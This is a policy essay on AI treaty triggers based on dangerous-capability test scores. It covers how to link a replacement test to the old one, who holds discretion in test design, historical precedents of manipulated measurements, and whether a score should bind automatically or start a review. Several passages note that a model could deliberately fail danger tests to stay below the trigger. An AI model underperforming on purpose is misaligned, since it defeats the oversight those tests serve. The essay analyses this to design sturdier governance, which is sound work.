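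3. Only the council may change the trigger level, by a two-thirds vote. The proposer must provide evidence that models at the current level do more or less harm than the parties assumed. Converting the level to an equivalent score under paragraph 2 is not a change of level.
4. If delay would endanger security, the head of the secretariat may lower the level for 30 days. The original level then returns unless the council confirms the lower one by a two-thirds vote.
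5. Each year the secretariat reports whether Test T is still sound. If it is not, and no replacement is in force six months later, the duty applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP until one is.
6. Every change binds all parties. Replacing the test does not release a model that has already reached the trigger level.

Under paragraphs 2 and 3, a replacement test takes effect unless a majority of the council rejects it, while a new trigger level takes effect only if a majority approves it. In a council of only the United States and China, a majority means both, so neither could block a replacement test alone, but either could veto a new trigger level. A state that distrusts the secretariat might ask for a third of the council to be able to reject a test, but in a council of two, that would let either state block a test alone.

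Paragraph 5 discourages states from blocking a replacement. A government that wants to protect its developers would gain little by keeping a leaked test, because a blunter limit would take over. That limit would catch some harmless models and could penalise states for a delay caused by the secretariat. States might therefore want the right to propose a replacement themselves.

The clause doesn't cover new dangers. Under the Montreal Protocol's approach, adding a test for a new danger would require an amendment, as adding a new chemical does, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows additions through its annex. As a compromise, the parties could list the dangers they accept as covered, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The council could then adopt a test for any listed danger by a two-thirds vote, and only a test for an unlisted danger would need ratification.

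### Linking the old test to the new one

A harder test needs a lower trigger score to cover the same models. The secretariat finds that score by running both tests on the reference models under the same conditions. The invented results below are for five of those models. Test U is the proposed replacement and also has 200 tasks.

| Reference model | Test T | Test U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 13% |
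| B | 52% | 20% |
| C | 58% | 24% |
| D | 66% | 30% |
| E | 78% | 44% |

The trigger level of 60% on Test T lies a quarter of the way from model C to model D. A quarter of the way between their scores on Test U is:

24 + (2/8) × 6 = 25.5%

The duty should therefore begin at 25.5% on Test U, or 51 tasks. If the parties kept the 60% threshold, the duty would not cover even model E. If both tests follow the capability index formula with a slope of 0.1, that mistake would raise the trigger by about 15 index points, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate.

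Linking requires models that score near the trigger level, but they can be old. If every leading model scores 97% on Test T, the secretariat can use older models that score around 60%. Companies withdraw old models from sale, so the treaty should require them to keep unchanged copies available, along with the software that ran them. The reference set should exclude models whose developers trained them toward Test T, because their distorted scores would distort the new level.

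Chance also affects the linked level. If the secretariat used a single model near the trigger and drew separate tasks for each test, the linked level would have a standard error of about 4 points on Test U. Averaging over 16 similar models, each with its own draw of tasks for each test, would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

Small errors can build up when each new test is linked only to the one before. If every replacement made the trigger one point more lenient, four replacements would make it four points more lenient without a vote. The secretariat can limit this drift by also checking each new test against the reference models' original scores on Test T.

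### When the two tests disagree

During the changeover, a new model might reach the level on one test but not the other. For example, it might score 63% on Test T, where the level is 60%, and 24% on Test U, where the level is 25.5%. The clause needs a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule affects both kinds of error. The table uses the two models from the earlier examples, which would solve 57% and 63% of all possible Test T tasks and about 23% and 28% of all possible Test U tasks. It assumes that luck on one test is independent of luck on the other.

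| The duty begins if the model reaches the level on | 57% model triggers | 63% model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Test T | 22% | 17% |
| Either test | 38% | 4% |
| Both tests | Under 5% | 37% |

An "either test" rule makes sense for an inspection. For a halt to training, the parties could keep Test T as the deciding test until a fixed date and order a fresh draw of both tests whenever the results conflict. They should choose the rule in advance, as with the level.

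The disagreement is more serious if the tests rank the reference models differently. A model that scores 52% on Test T might score 40% on Test U, where similar models score about 20%. Its developer may have trained it to do badly on Test T, or Test U may measure a skill that Test T misses. In the second case, no score on Test U is equivalent to 60% on Test T.

Annex B could include a check for this. Of 20 reference models, about one should fall outside the link's 95% prediction range by chance, and five or more would do so only about once in 400 times. If five or more did, the secretariat would lose its power to convert the level, and the council would have to set a new level from evidence about danger. Test T would stay in force until the council decided or, if Test T was no longer sound, until the deadline in paragraph 5.

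## Whether the test designer holds the discretion

A fixed trigger level prevents the secretariat's staff from deciding, model by model, which developer must stop. A critic can answer that the treaty only moves this discretion from officials, whom every government watches, to technicians who get little scrutiny. Every score depends on choices about the tasks, the weight of each kind of task, the grader, the running conditions, the version of the model and the date on which a new test replaces the old one. Whoever makes those choices can decide which models reach 60% without naming a developer.

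The test designer does hold the discretion. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that even for automated benchmarks, people first choose the tasks, data and metrics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises a plan for a US–Chinese agreement on AI and lists "who sets capability thresholds" among the questions the two countries would have to bargain over. He argues that they would still have to trust the classification rules and standards of evidence, however good the monitoring.

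Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry made a more general version of the argument in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012). They treat rankings and scores as a way of exercising power. An indicator contains an idea of what counts as good performance, and governments that use it may adopt that idea without debating it.

### Two fair tests that stop different models

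Suppose Test T covers three skills, and two models from rival companies have different strengths.

| Skill | Model X solves | Model Y solves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 80% | 50% |
| Exploiting flaws | 60% | 60% |
| Moving through a network unnoticed | 35% | 75% |

Because most attacks start with a flaw, one designer writes 100 tasks on finding flaws, 60 on exploiting them and 40 on networks. Model X solves 80 + 36 + 14 = 130 of the 200 tasks, or 65%. Model Y solves 50 + 36 + 30 = 116, or 58%, so only X has to stop.

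Another designer writes 40, 80 and 80 tasks, because a flaw does no harm until somebody uses it. X now solves 32 + 48 + 28 = 108 tasks, or 54%, and Y solves 20 + 48 + 60 = 128, or 64%, so only Y has to stop. Both designers could defend their choices to a panel of experts.

Adjusting the trigger level, as in the last section when one test replaced another, can't fix this. X scores lower than Y on the second mix, so any level that stopped X would also stop Y. The parties could avoid weights by setting a separate level for each skill, but they would then have three levels to argue about instead of one, and a model would have three chances to trigger the duty by luck.

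### What choosing in advance changes

Defenders of fixed scores can accept all of this and still argue that a test designer has less room for favoritism than an official who judges a known model. The designer chooses before the models exist, the choice applies to every model, and everyone can read it. The official can favor only that model's developer, while a designer who wants to spare X has to use the second mix, which also spares every other model with X's strengths and stops every model with Y's. Two years before either model exists, the designer probably doesn't know which company will be better at networks, and so can't tell which mix would help a favored company.

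Governments also have fewer chances to apply pressure, because they argue about the mix once every few years instead of about each model. A state can try both mixes on its own models before it signs, which it cannot do with an official's future judgements.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that the designer is choosing blind, which is least likely when a test needs replacing. By then the leading models exist, the secretariat has scored them, and only a few companies are near the trigger. A designer who knows that X and Y are both close to 60% knows whom each mix would stop.

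The reply also fails if anyone can change the test during a case, because a designer who can choose which complaints to investigate can then choose the result. Suppose a model solves 119 of the 200 tasks, one short of the trigger, and somebody then finds ten faulty tasks. If the model failed all ten, removing them raises its score to 119/190, or 62.6%, and the duty begins. If it solved all ten, removing them lowers its score to 109/190, or 57.4%.

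If the test designer keeps the tasks secret, outsiders can't check whether the mix is fair or whether this month's tasks match last month's.

### The formula behind a treaty violation

All three problems affected the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The number was the result of bargaining. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state then raised the proposal to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. They think the most likely reason for choosing 150 was that it disturbed the American weapons program least. Negotiators who set a number in advance know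 their own side's plans, even if they don't know their rival's.

The limit took effect only in 1976. Before then, both sides could test new warheads at full strength, and the American ones had yields about two to seven times the limit. A delayed start to an AI treaty would similarly let companies finish models above the trigger level.

Neither country could measure the other's explosions directly, so American analysts estimated yields from the seismic waves. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

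log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the wave used in this formula, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produced a higher reading in Kazakhstan, and analysts had to subtract a correction before using the formula. They had known about this kind of error since 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The table shows how much the correction changes the yield estimate for a reading of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached after 1976.

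| Correction | Source of the correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | American practice until 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | American government from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh | 173 kilotons |

A correction of 0.5 would have put the same explosion at the legal limit.

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Choosing which kind of error to risk is like choosing between confidence bounds on Test T, and American scientists made that choice without Soviet agreement. According to van der Vink and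 Paine, the small correction was why the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990.

Opponents of the treaty also blamed the formula, but for the opposite reason. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Carter White House of introducing the correction to make illegal tests look legal. Soviet yields then roughly doubled within a year, and Anderson's *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats On Test Ban* (1982) reported that intelligence experts suspected the new method had been leaked to Moscow. Since the tests took place at the same site, no correction could explain the increase. The Heritage report argued that if the later tests were legal, the Soviet Union must have kept its earlier ones below half the limit for almost three years, and described this as hard to believe.

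That argument had some force, but a separate measurement counted against it. Evernden and Marsh also estimated yields from seismic surface waves, which the difference in rock hardly affects. The two kinds of estimate agreed for the Kazakhstan tests when the correction was about 0.45. Five large tests still averaged about 175 kilotons, but Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the correction or the formula could explain this.

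The final decision was political. Hafemeister writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six American agencies split three to three in 1987 over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, and that the dispute was about the size of the correction. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation, and President Bush reversed the decision in 1990. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, believes the process was politicised to relieve pressure on the United States to accept a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine also point out that the institutions judging whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing.

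In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure an American explosion with a cable method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismic readings. By press accounts, the cables registered 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. American officials declared the test clearly legal. Given the method's 30% margin of error, the yield could have been within the limit, but measurement error had counted against the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan.

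As a partial remedy, the treaty required both countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange the true yields of two explosions for each distinct testing area so that each side could calibrate its formula. The exchange did not happen until 1988 because the United States had not sought ratification. The drafters could also have written the formula into the treaty, since sound methods had been in print for several years, according to *Lies that stopped a test ban*. For a score trigger, the equivalent would be to agree on how raw results become a score, and to try the method on models from both sides, before the duty takes effect.

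### An index that changed under pressure

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Verdict reports that leaders including Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin based national targets on it, and that the Bank made some loans conditional on a better rank. Governments therefore had good reason to care about even small changes in their rank.

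In June 2020 the World Bank received internal reports of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of its Doing Business index. The Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) acknowledged data changes inconsistent with the index's methodology. The Bank ordered a review of all changes that staff had made after the normal data checks in the last five editions. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, later examined about 80,000 documents and found irregularities affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 the Bank announced that it was ending the index.

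China's rank in the 2018 edition had risen seven places, to 78, during what CFO describes as sensitive negotiations over an increase in the Bank's capital. Investigators found "two distinct types of pressure" behind the changes to China's data, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. One came from the office of the Bank's president, which pressed staff to change the methodology so that China's score would rise, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The investigation also raised questions about Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior Bank official and later head of the International Monetary Fund. She rejected its findings about her role.

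For a treaty, pressure to change the methodology is more worrying than pressure to alter one country's figures. Staff who alter figures break a rule and leave a trail, whereas a new methodology applies to every country and can look like an improvement, even if somebody chose it for its effect on one of them. Common rules were therefore weak protection once insiders could see who would gain from a change. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, notes that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

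### Who owns and pays for AI tests

The Bank needed money from governments that it ranked, and organisations that test AI models often take money from the companies that build them. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though Epoch AI relies more on donations. One donor, Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It discloses these interests and says it cares deeply about being free to publish what it believes, regardless of who funds it. That policy may be adequate for a research group, but a treaty should probably forbid test designers from holding such stocks, because a test result that halted a leading company could lower the value of the designer's investments.

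FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, shows how much control a sponsor can have. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

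Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was verbal, according to an Epoch AI statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about such agreements from the start. It sells access to the grading programs for a newer set of unsolved problems, and commits to offering that access uniformly, without exclusive deals.

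Withholding 50 solutions is a sensible defence when a company wants a high score, because it can't train a model on answers it doesn't have. It would do little for a danger test, where a company may want a low score, because a model only has to recognise a question to fail it on purpose. A company that owned Test T could keep its model below 60% without seeing the answers, so under a score trigger the questions need as much protection as the solutions.

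The Epoch Capabilities Index raises a similar concern about funding. Google DeepMind funded the underlying research and collaborated on it, and the index ranks Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI says the index is an independent product and that it has full rights to it. The funding is a reason to check the method, but it isn't evidence of bias.

The choice of benchmarks gives the designer more direct influence. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are reasonable for tracking progress, but they don't include danger. On an image benchmark, Gemini models scored higher than the index predicted and Claude models scored lower, so adding image benchmarks would tend to raise Gemini's index values relative to Claude's, just as adding network tasks to Test T raises Y's score relative to X's.

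New benchmarks can also move a model across the trigger without changing any of its own results. In the earlier example, the anchors Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) had raw abilities of 1.8 and 2.6, and a model at 3.0 got 160. Suppose new results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.7 and leave the other two unchanged. The model's value becomes:

130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.8) / (2.7 − 1.8) = 156.7

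A duty that began at 160 would no longer apply to it. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so a model at 174 would lose about 5 points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate. Drafters could reduce the problem by choosing one anchor model just below the trigger level and one just above it.

Epoch AI's rough plan is to keep the current anchors as it adds benchmarks. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also mentions plans to let users who disagree with its choice of benchmarks select their own. That would help researchers and governments see how much the choice matters, but a treaty needs one official version. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic already runs an internal version of the index with many benchmarks of its own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

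### Limits on the designer

One way to limit the designer's power is to divide the work. The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same national institutes set the threshold, run the tests and give the verdict, whereas the sample clause in the last section splits the work between an independent institute, the secretariat and the council. This division helps only if it also limits what each body knows. The institute can calibrate new tasks on old reference models, so it doesn't need to see current models' scores. The treaty's budget should fund the institute, with the amount fixed several years ahead, so that neither a company nor a displeased government can cut off its money.

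Rival states could also design the test together. They should first agree on the number of tasks for each skill, then each write half the tasks for every skill. Splitting the total evenly isn't enough alone to make the test fair. If X's home state wrote 100 network tasks and Y's wrote 100 on finding flaws, X would score 57.5% and Y 62.5%.

Joint authorship creates a new risk, because each state could leak its half of the tasks to its own companies. Suppose a model that can solve 66% of the tasks scores 66% on the rival's half but only 52% on its home state's half, for a total of 59%. The standard error of the gap between two such 100-task scores is about 7 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in that direction only about one time in fifty. The secretariat would have good reason to order new tasks from a third country.

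To stop a designer from secretly replacing tasks, the treaty could require a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, like the hashes that inspectors can use to identify a model. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The designer adds a long random string to each task and its scoring key, so that nobody can find the task by guessing, and publishes the 200 hashes before any model takes the test.
2. The secretariat runs the test.
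3. The council picks 20 tasks at random, and inspectors from several states check that what the model received matches the published hashes.

If the designer had replaced 20 of the 200 tasks, this check would catch at least one replacement about 89% of the time. Only 20 tasks would lose some of their secrecy. However, the designer must publish a single set of hashes, or it could prepare several tests and later reveal the most convenient one. The parties also can't tell from the hashes whether the original tasks were fair, so they need to publish the mix of skills and the scoring rules, and release old tasks when they retire them.

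A random draw from a large bank prevents the designer from picking tasks with a particular model in mind. Two rival states can produce the random number together. Each chooses a number, adds a random string as before, and publishes the hash. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks the computer draws. Neither can control the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. A state might refuse to reveal its number after working out that the draw would hurt its company, so the treaty should have the secretariat make the draw in that case. The draw should take a fixed number of tasks for each skill, because otherwise the mix of skills could vary by chance.

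The sample clause lets the designer replace up to 50 tasks a year, even while a model is being tested. It needs another sentence: "A model takes the version of the test in force on the day its developer submits the model."

Some corrections are necessary during a case, so a complete ban on changes would go too far. If the American government had frozen its seismic formula in 1976, it would have gone on treating a reading of 6.2 as 630 kilotons. When somebody finds a faulty task during a case, a panel that can't see which models solved it could decide whether to remove it, then apply the decision to every model that took the same version. The panel should examine all 200 tasks, including those that nobody has complained about.

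## Letting the score bind automatically or using it to start a review

Even if Test T is fair, negotiators must decide whether a score of 60% stops training automatically or only starts an investigation. AI companies have tried versions of both in their safety policies. Anthropic's approach is the best documented, and it has moved steadily from preset tests toward judgement.

### How Anthropic's thresholds became judgements

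Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Part of the policy worked like a score trigger, because it named tests in advance and automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that reached the threshold for copying itself and surviving without human help.

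The company removed that automatic link in October 2024. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching the same level then only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such a model wouldn't need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped relying on prespecified tests and required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It said that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

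A treaty would face both problems, but a company can change its rules much more easily. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses under the first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Tests in one field weren't designed to show the required safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were plausible, since hurried tests can underestimate a model. But the company itself decided whether its lapses mattered and how to relax the rule, and a state would be unlikely to let a rival do the same under a treaty.

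In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter level 3 safeguards before deciding whether the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tasks, so the company could no longer rule out that it had this ability. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further evidence put the model below the threshold. Test scores informed the decision to apply the safeguards, but no particular score triggered it.

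Anthropic was also relaxing other commitments. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define level 4, and quotes a spokesperson calling the 2023 version "outdated". That March, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to prepare tests for each level in advance, explaining that capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. That may be true, but the company dropped the commitment just as it was about to need those tests.

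In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question either.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't, because pausing while others continued might leave the least careful developers in the lead. A treaty could solve that problem by binding everyone, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the tests.

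Hard cases still depend on judgement. In one exercise, experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological design work. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees but asks what number would have changed the answer. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good.

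In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also predicts that a company would find a way around a threshold if a model had technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would restrict an obviously risky model even if it technically hadn't crossed the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when the result seems wrong, because otherwise the commitment is worth little. That argument is stronger for a treaty, because each party has to predict what a rival will do.

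### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, used scores mainly as a warning. The company planned to run "early warning evaluations" with a set pass condition and to draw up a response plan if a model met it.

OpenAI described its thresholds in words, such as the "meaningfully improved assistance" mentioned earlier. In July 2025 it made a choice much like Anthropic's in May, applying its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks, without definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. In these cases a high score started a review or justified a precaution, and the company's staff decided what else to do.

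### An index close to the line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a number. The threshold is met if a model replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

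Besides the doubling itself, the threshold requires that automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of it and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic revised the wording in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic tracks progress partly with its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Whether a treaty trigger set at 2.0 was met would have depended on which models and method the annex specified. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration,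 a share that no benchmark can measure.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

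On November 9, Anthropic published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second is a forecast. Using a forecast lets a company act before the benchmark trend confirms the acceleration. But METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast.

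Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits important information, the policy requires an outside review. The company also plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and search them for signs of trouble. On November 30 it voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

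### Safety cases or limits on computing

If scores can't settle hard cases, a government can let experts judge each model, or it can restrict something easier to measure. Supporters of slowing AI development disagreed about which to do in late 2026.

Amodei would let government block dangerous models and would also require risk assessments and independent audits. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might get ahead. Case-by-case blocking has the advantage of letting harmless models continue.

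*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project blog, criticises a related plan in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. The first of its two main objections is that blocking dangerous deployments is too narrow and may come too late. Thieves could steal a company's research methods before it deployed anything, and a company that slows down only when danger is imminent may not stop in time.

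The second is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on what Westover calls "unprincipled judgements" while companies pressed them to approve their models. The auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and they could officially approve a dangerous model.

The first objection has less force against Amodei's outline, because the outline also covers internal training runs and the use of new models in research. The second applies fully, because somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives the second objection some support. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)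 found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But METR's criticism also shows that an outside reviewer can find a weak argument and publicly reject it.

As a stopgap, Westover suggests several limits that don't depend on judging each model. One would cap the computing that companies use for AI research, perhaps at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Another would bar models less than six months old from AI research. Such limits could start immediately, and a company that accepted one would show that it is serious by giving something up. Ideally, Westover would have a competent organisation continually judge how much AI research is safe, but he considers that infeasible to agree on or legislate.

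The main objection to a computing cap is that computing is only indirectly linked to danger. Suppose a cap cuts research computing to 10% of its former level. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, the remaining computing would do 90% of the former work after two years (0.1 × 3 × 3). Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under the cap, because finding better ones also takes computing, but regulators would still have to keep tightening the cap. METR's study also suggests that more computing isn't the only source of faster progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

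A cap would also stop harmless projects and, unless it were exempt, safety research. With an exemption, somebody would have to classify each use. When an engineer tests a new coding model on a customer's software, the same computing can serve the customer and produce data for training the next model. An official who classifies such work has some of the discretion that the cap was supposed to avoid.

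Both approaches carry the risk of falling behind a rival. Westover accepts that pausing for too long could help an adversary, but thinks the United States leads China by several months and that much Chinese progress depends on American work. The lead matters less under a treaty that binds both countries, if each can detect the other's cheating.

A score trigger avoids some of the favoritism that worries Westover, because auditors cannot apply a different 60% line to each company. It doesn't avoid the cliff problem, since the model must exist before anyone can test it. It also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. The parties could tie testing to training compute, for example by requiring a developer to run Test T each time a model's compute doubles.

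### Four ways to use the same score

Suppose a model scores 63% on Test T, and the available evidence suggests a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Its developer argues that the model can solve separate security puzzles but can't combine the steps into an attack. The outcome depends on whether, under the treaty, the score binds automatically or starts a review.

| Design | What happens to the model | Who has to prove what |
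|---|---|---|
| Automatic duty | Training stops until the council votes to allow it | Nobody has to prove danger, but the developer must win votes |
| Rebuttable presumption | Training stops until the developer proves that the model is safe enough | The developer must prove safety once the score reaches 60% |
| Score opens a review | Training continues during an investigation | The secretariat must prove danger |
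| Duty unless tests rule danger out | Training stops, because 63% doesn't rule danger out | The developer must show a low enough score from the start |

The burden of proof can matter more than the evidence. In the first section's example, a missed trigger does 99 times as much harm as a false one, so the duty is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. If a model's chance of being dangerous is between 1% and 50%, the developer may continue when the secretariat has to prove that danger is more likely than not, but must stop when the developer has to prove that the chance is below 1%.

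If a false trigger does 1 unit of harm, stopping the model in this example has an expected harm of 0.95 units (95% × 1), and continuing has an expected harm of 4.95 units (5% × 99). A review that required proof of probable danger would therefore let the model continue, even though stopping it has the lower expected harm. The parties could avoid this by letting the secretariat act once it shows a 1% chance of danger. The secretariat would still bear the burden of proof.

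The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its particular model doesn't. A rebuttable presumption like this gives a developer more protection than the automatic duty because it entitles the developer to a decision based on evidence. In a council of the United States and China, either state could refuse to release the other's model for reasons unrelated to safety, so the treaty needs an independent panel to make that decision.

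Westover's second objection applies to that panel too. If nobody can make a sound safety case for a dangerous level of ability, an honest panel would reject nearly every rebuttal, and the presumption would work like an automatic halt with no appeal. A panel under pressure might accept weak arguments instead. The treaty could reduce this risk by listing the evidence the panel may accept, such as a model's repeated failure to carry out a realistic network attack under strong elicitation.

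A review is less likely than an automatic trigger to restrict harmless models, but the developer benefits from delay if training continues during the review. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. At METR's November 2026 rate, the best models' time horizons would grow about 1.6-fold in that time, so the secretariat might judge an outdated version. The parties could let training continue for 30 days and then stop it until the review ends. This would give the developer a reason to supply records quickly, though the secretariat would also need a deadline.

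### Who gains from a weak test

Under the first three designs, a developer gains if Test T often misses danger, because a low score doesn't trigger the duty. A model that would solve 63% of all possible tasks would score below 60%, and so not trigger the duty, about 28% of the time on a 50-task test but only 4% of the time on an 800-task test. The developer therefore has no reason to pay for a longer test.

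The incentive reverses if the duty applies unless tests rule out danger. Suppose another model scores 56%, and the treaty lifts the duty only if the upper confidence bound is below 60%. The bound is 1.645 standard errors above the score, as before.

| Tasks in the test | Score | Upper bound | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 67.5% | Yes |
| 200 | 56% | 61.8% | Yes |
| 800 | 56% | 58.9% | No |

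This developer gains from a more precise test and might pay for the extra 600 tasks. A rival state might now prefer to keep the test short, so the treaty should let a developer request and fund a longer one that the secretariat runs.

The reversal applies only to imprecise tests. If testers use too small a token budget or a model deliberately fails, the score and its confidence bound both fall, so a developer gains from poor elicitation under all four designs. Adding tasks doesn't help, because it only measures the same artificially low ability more precisely.

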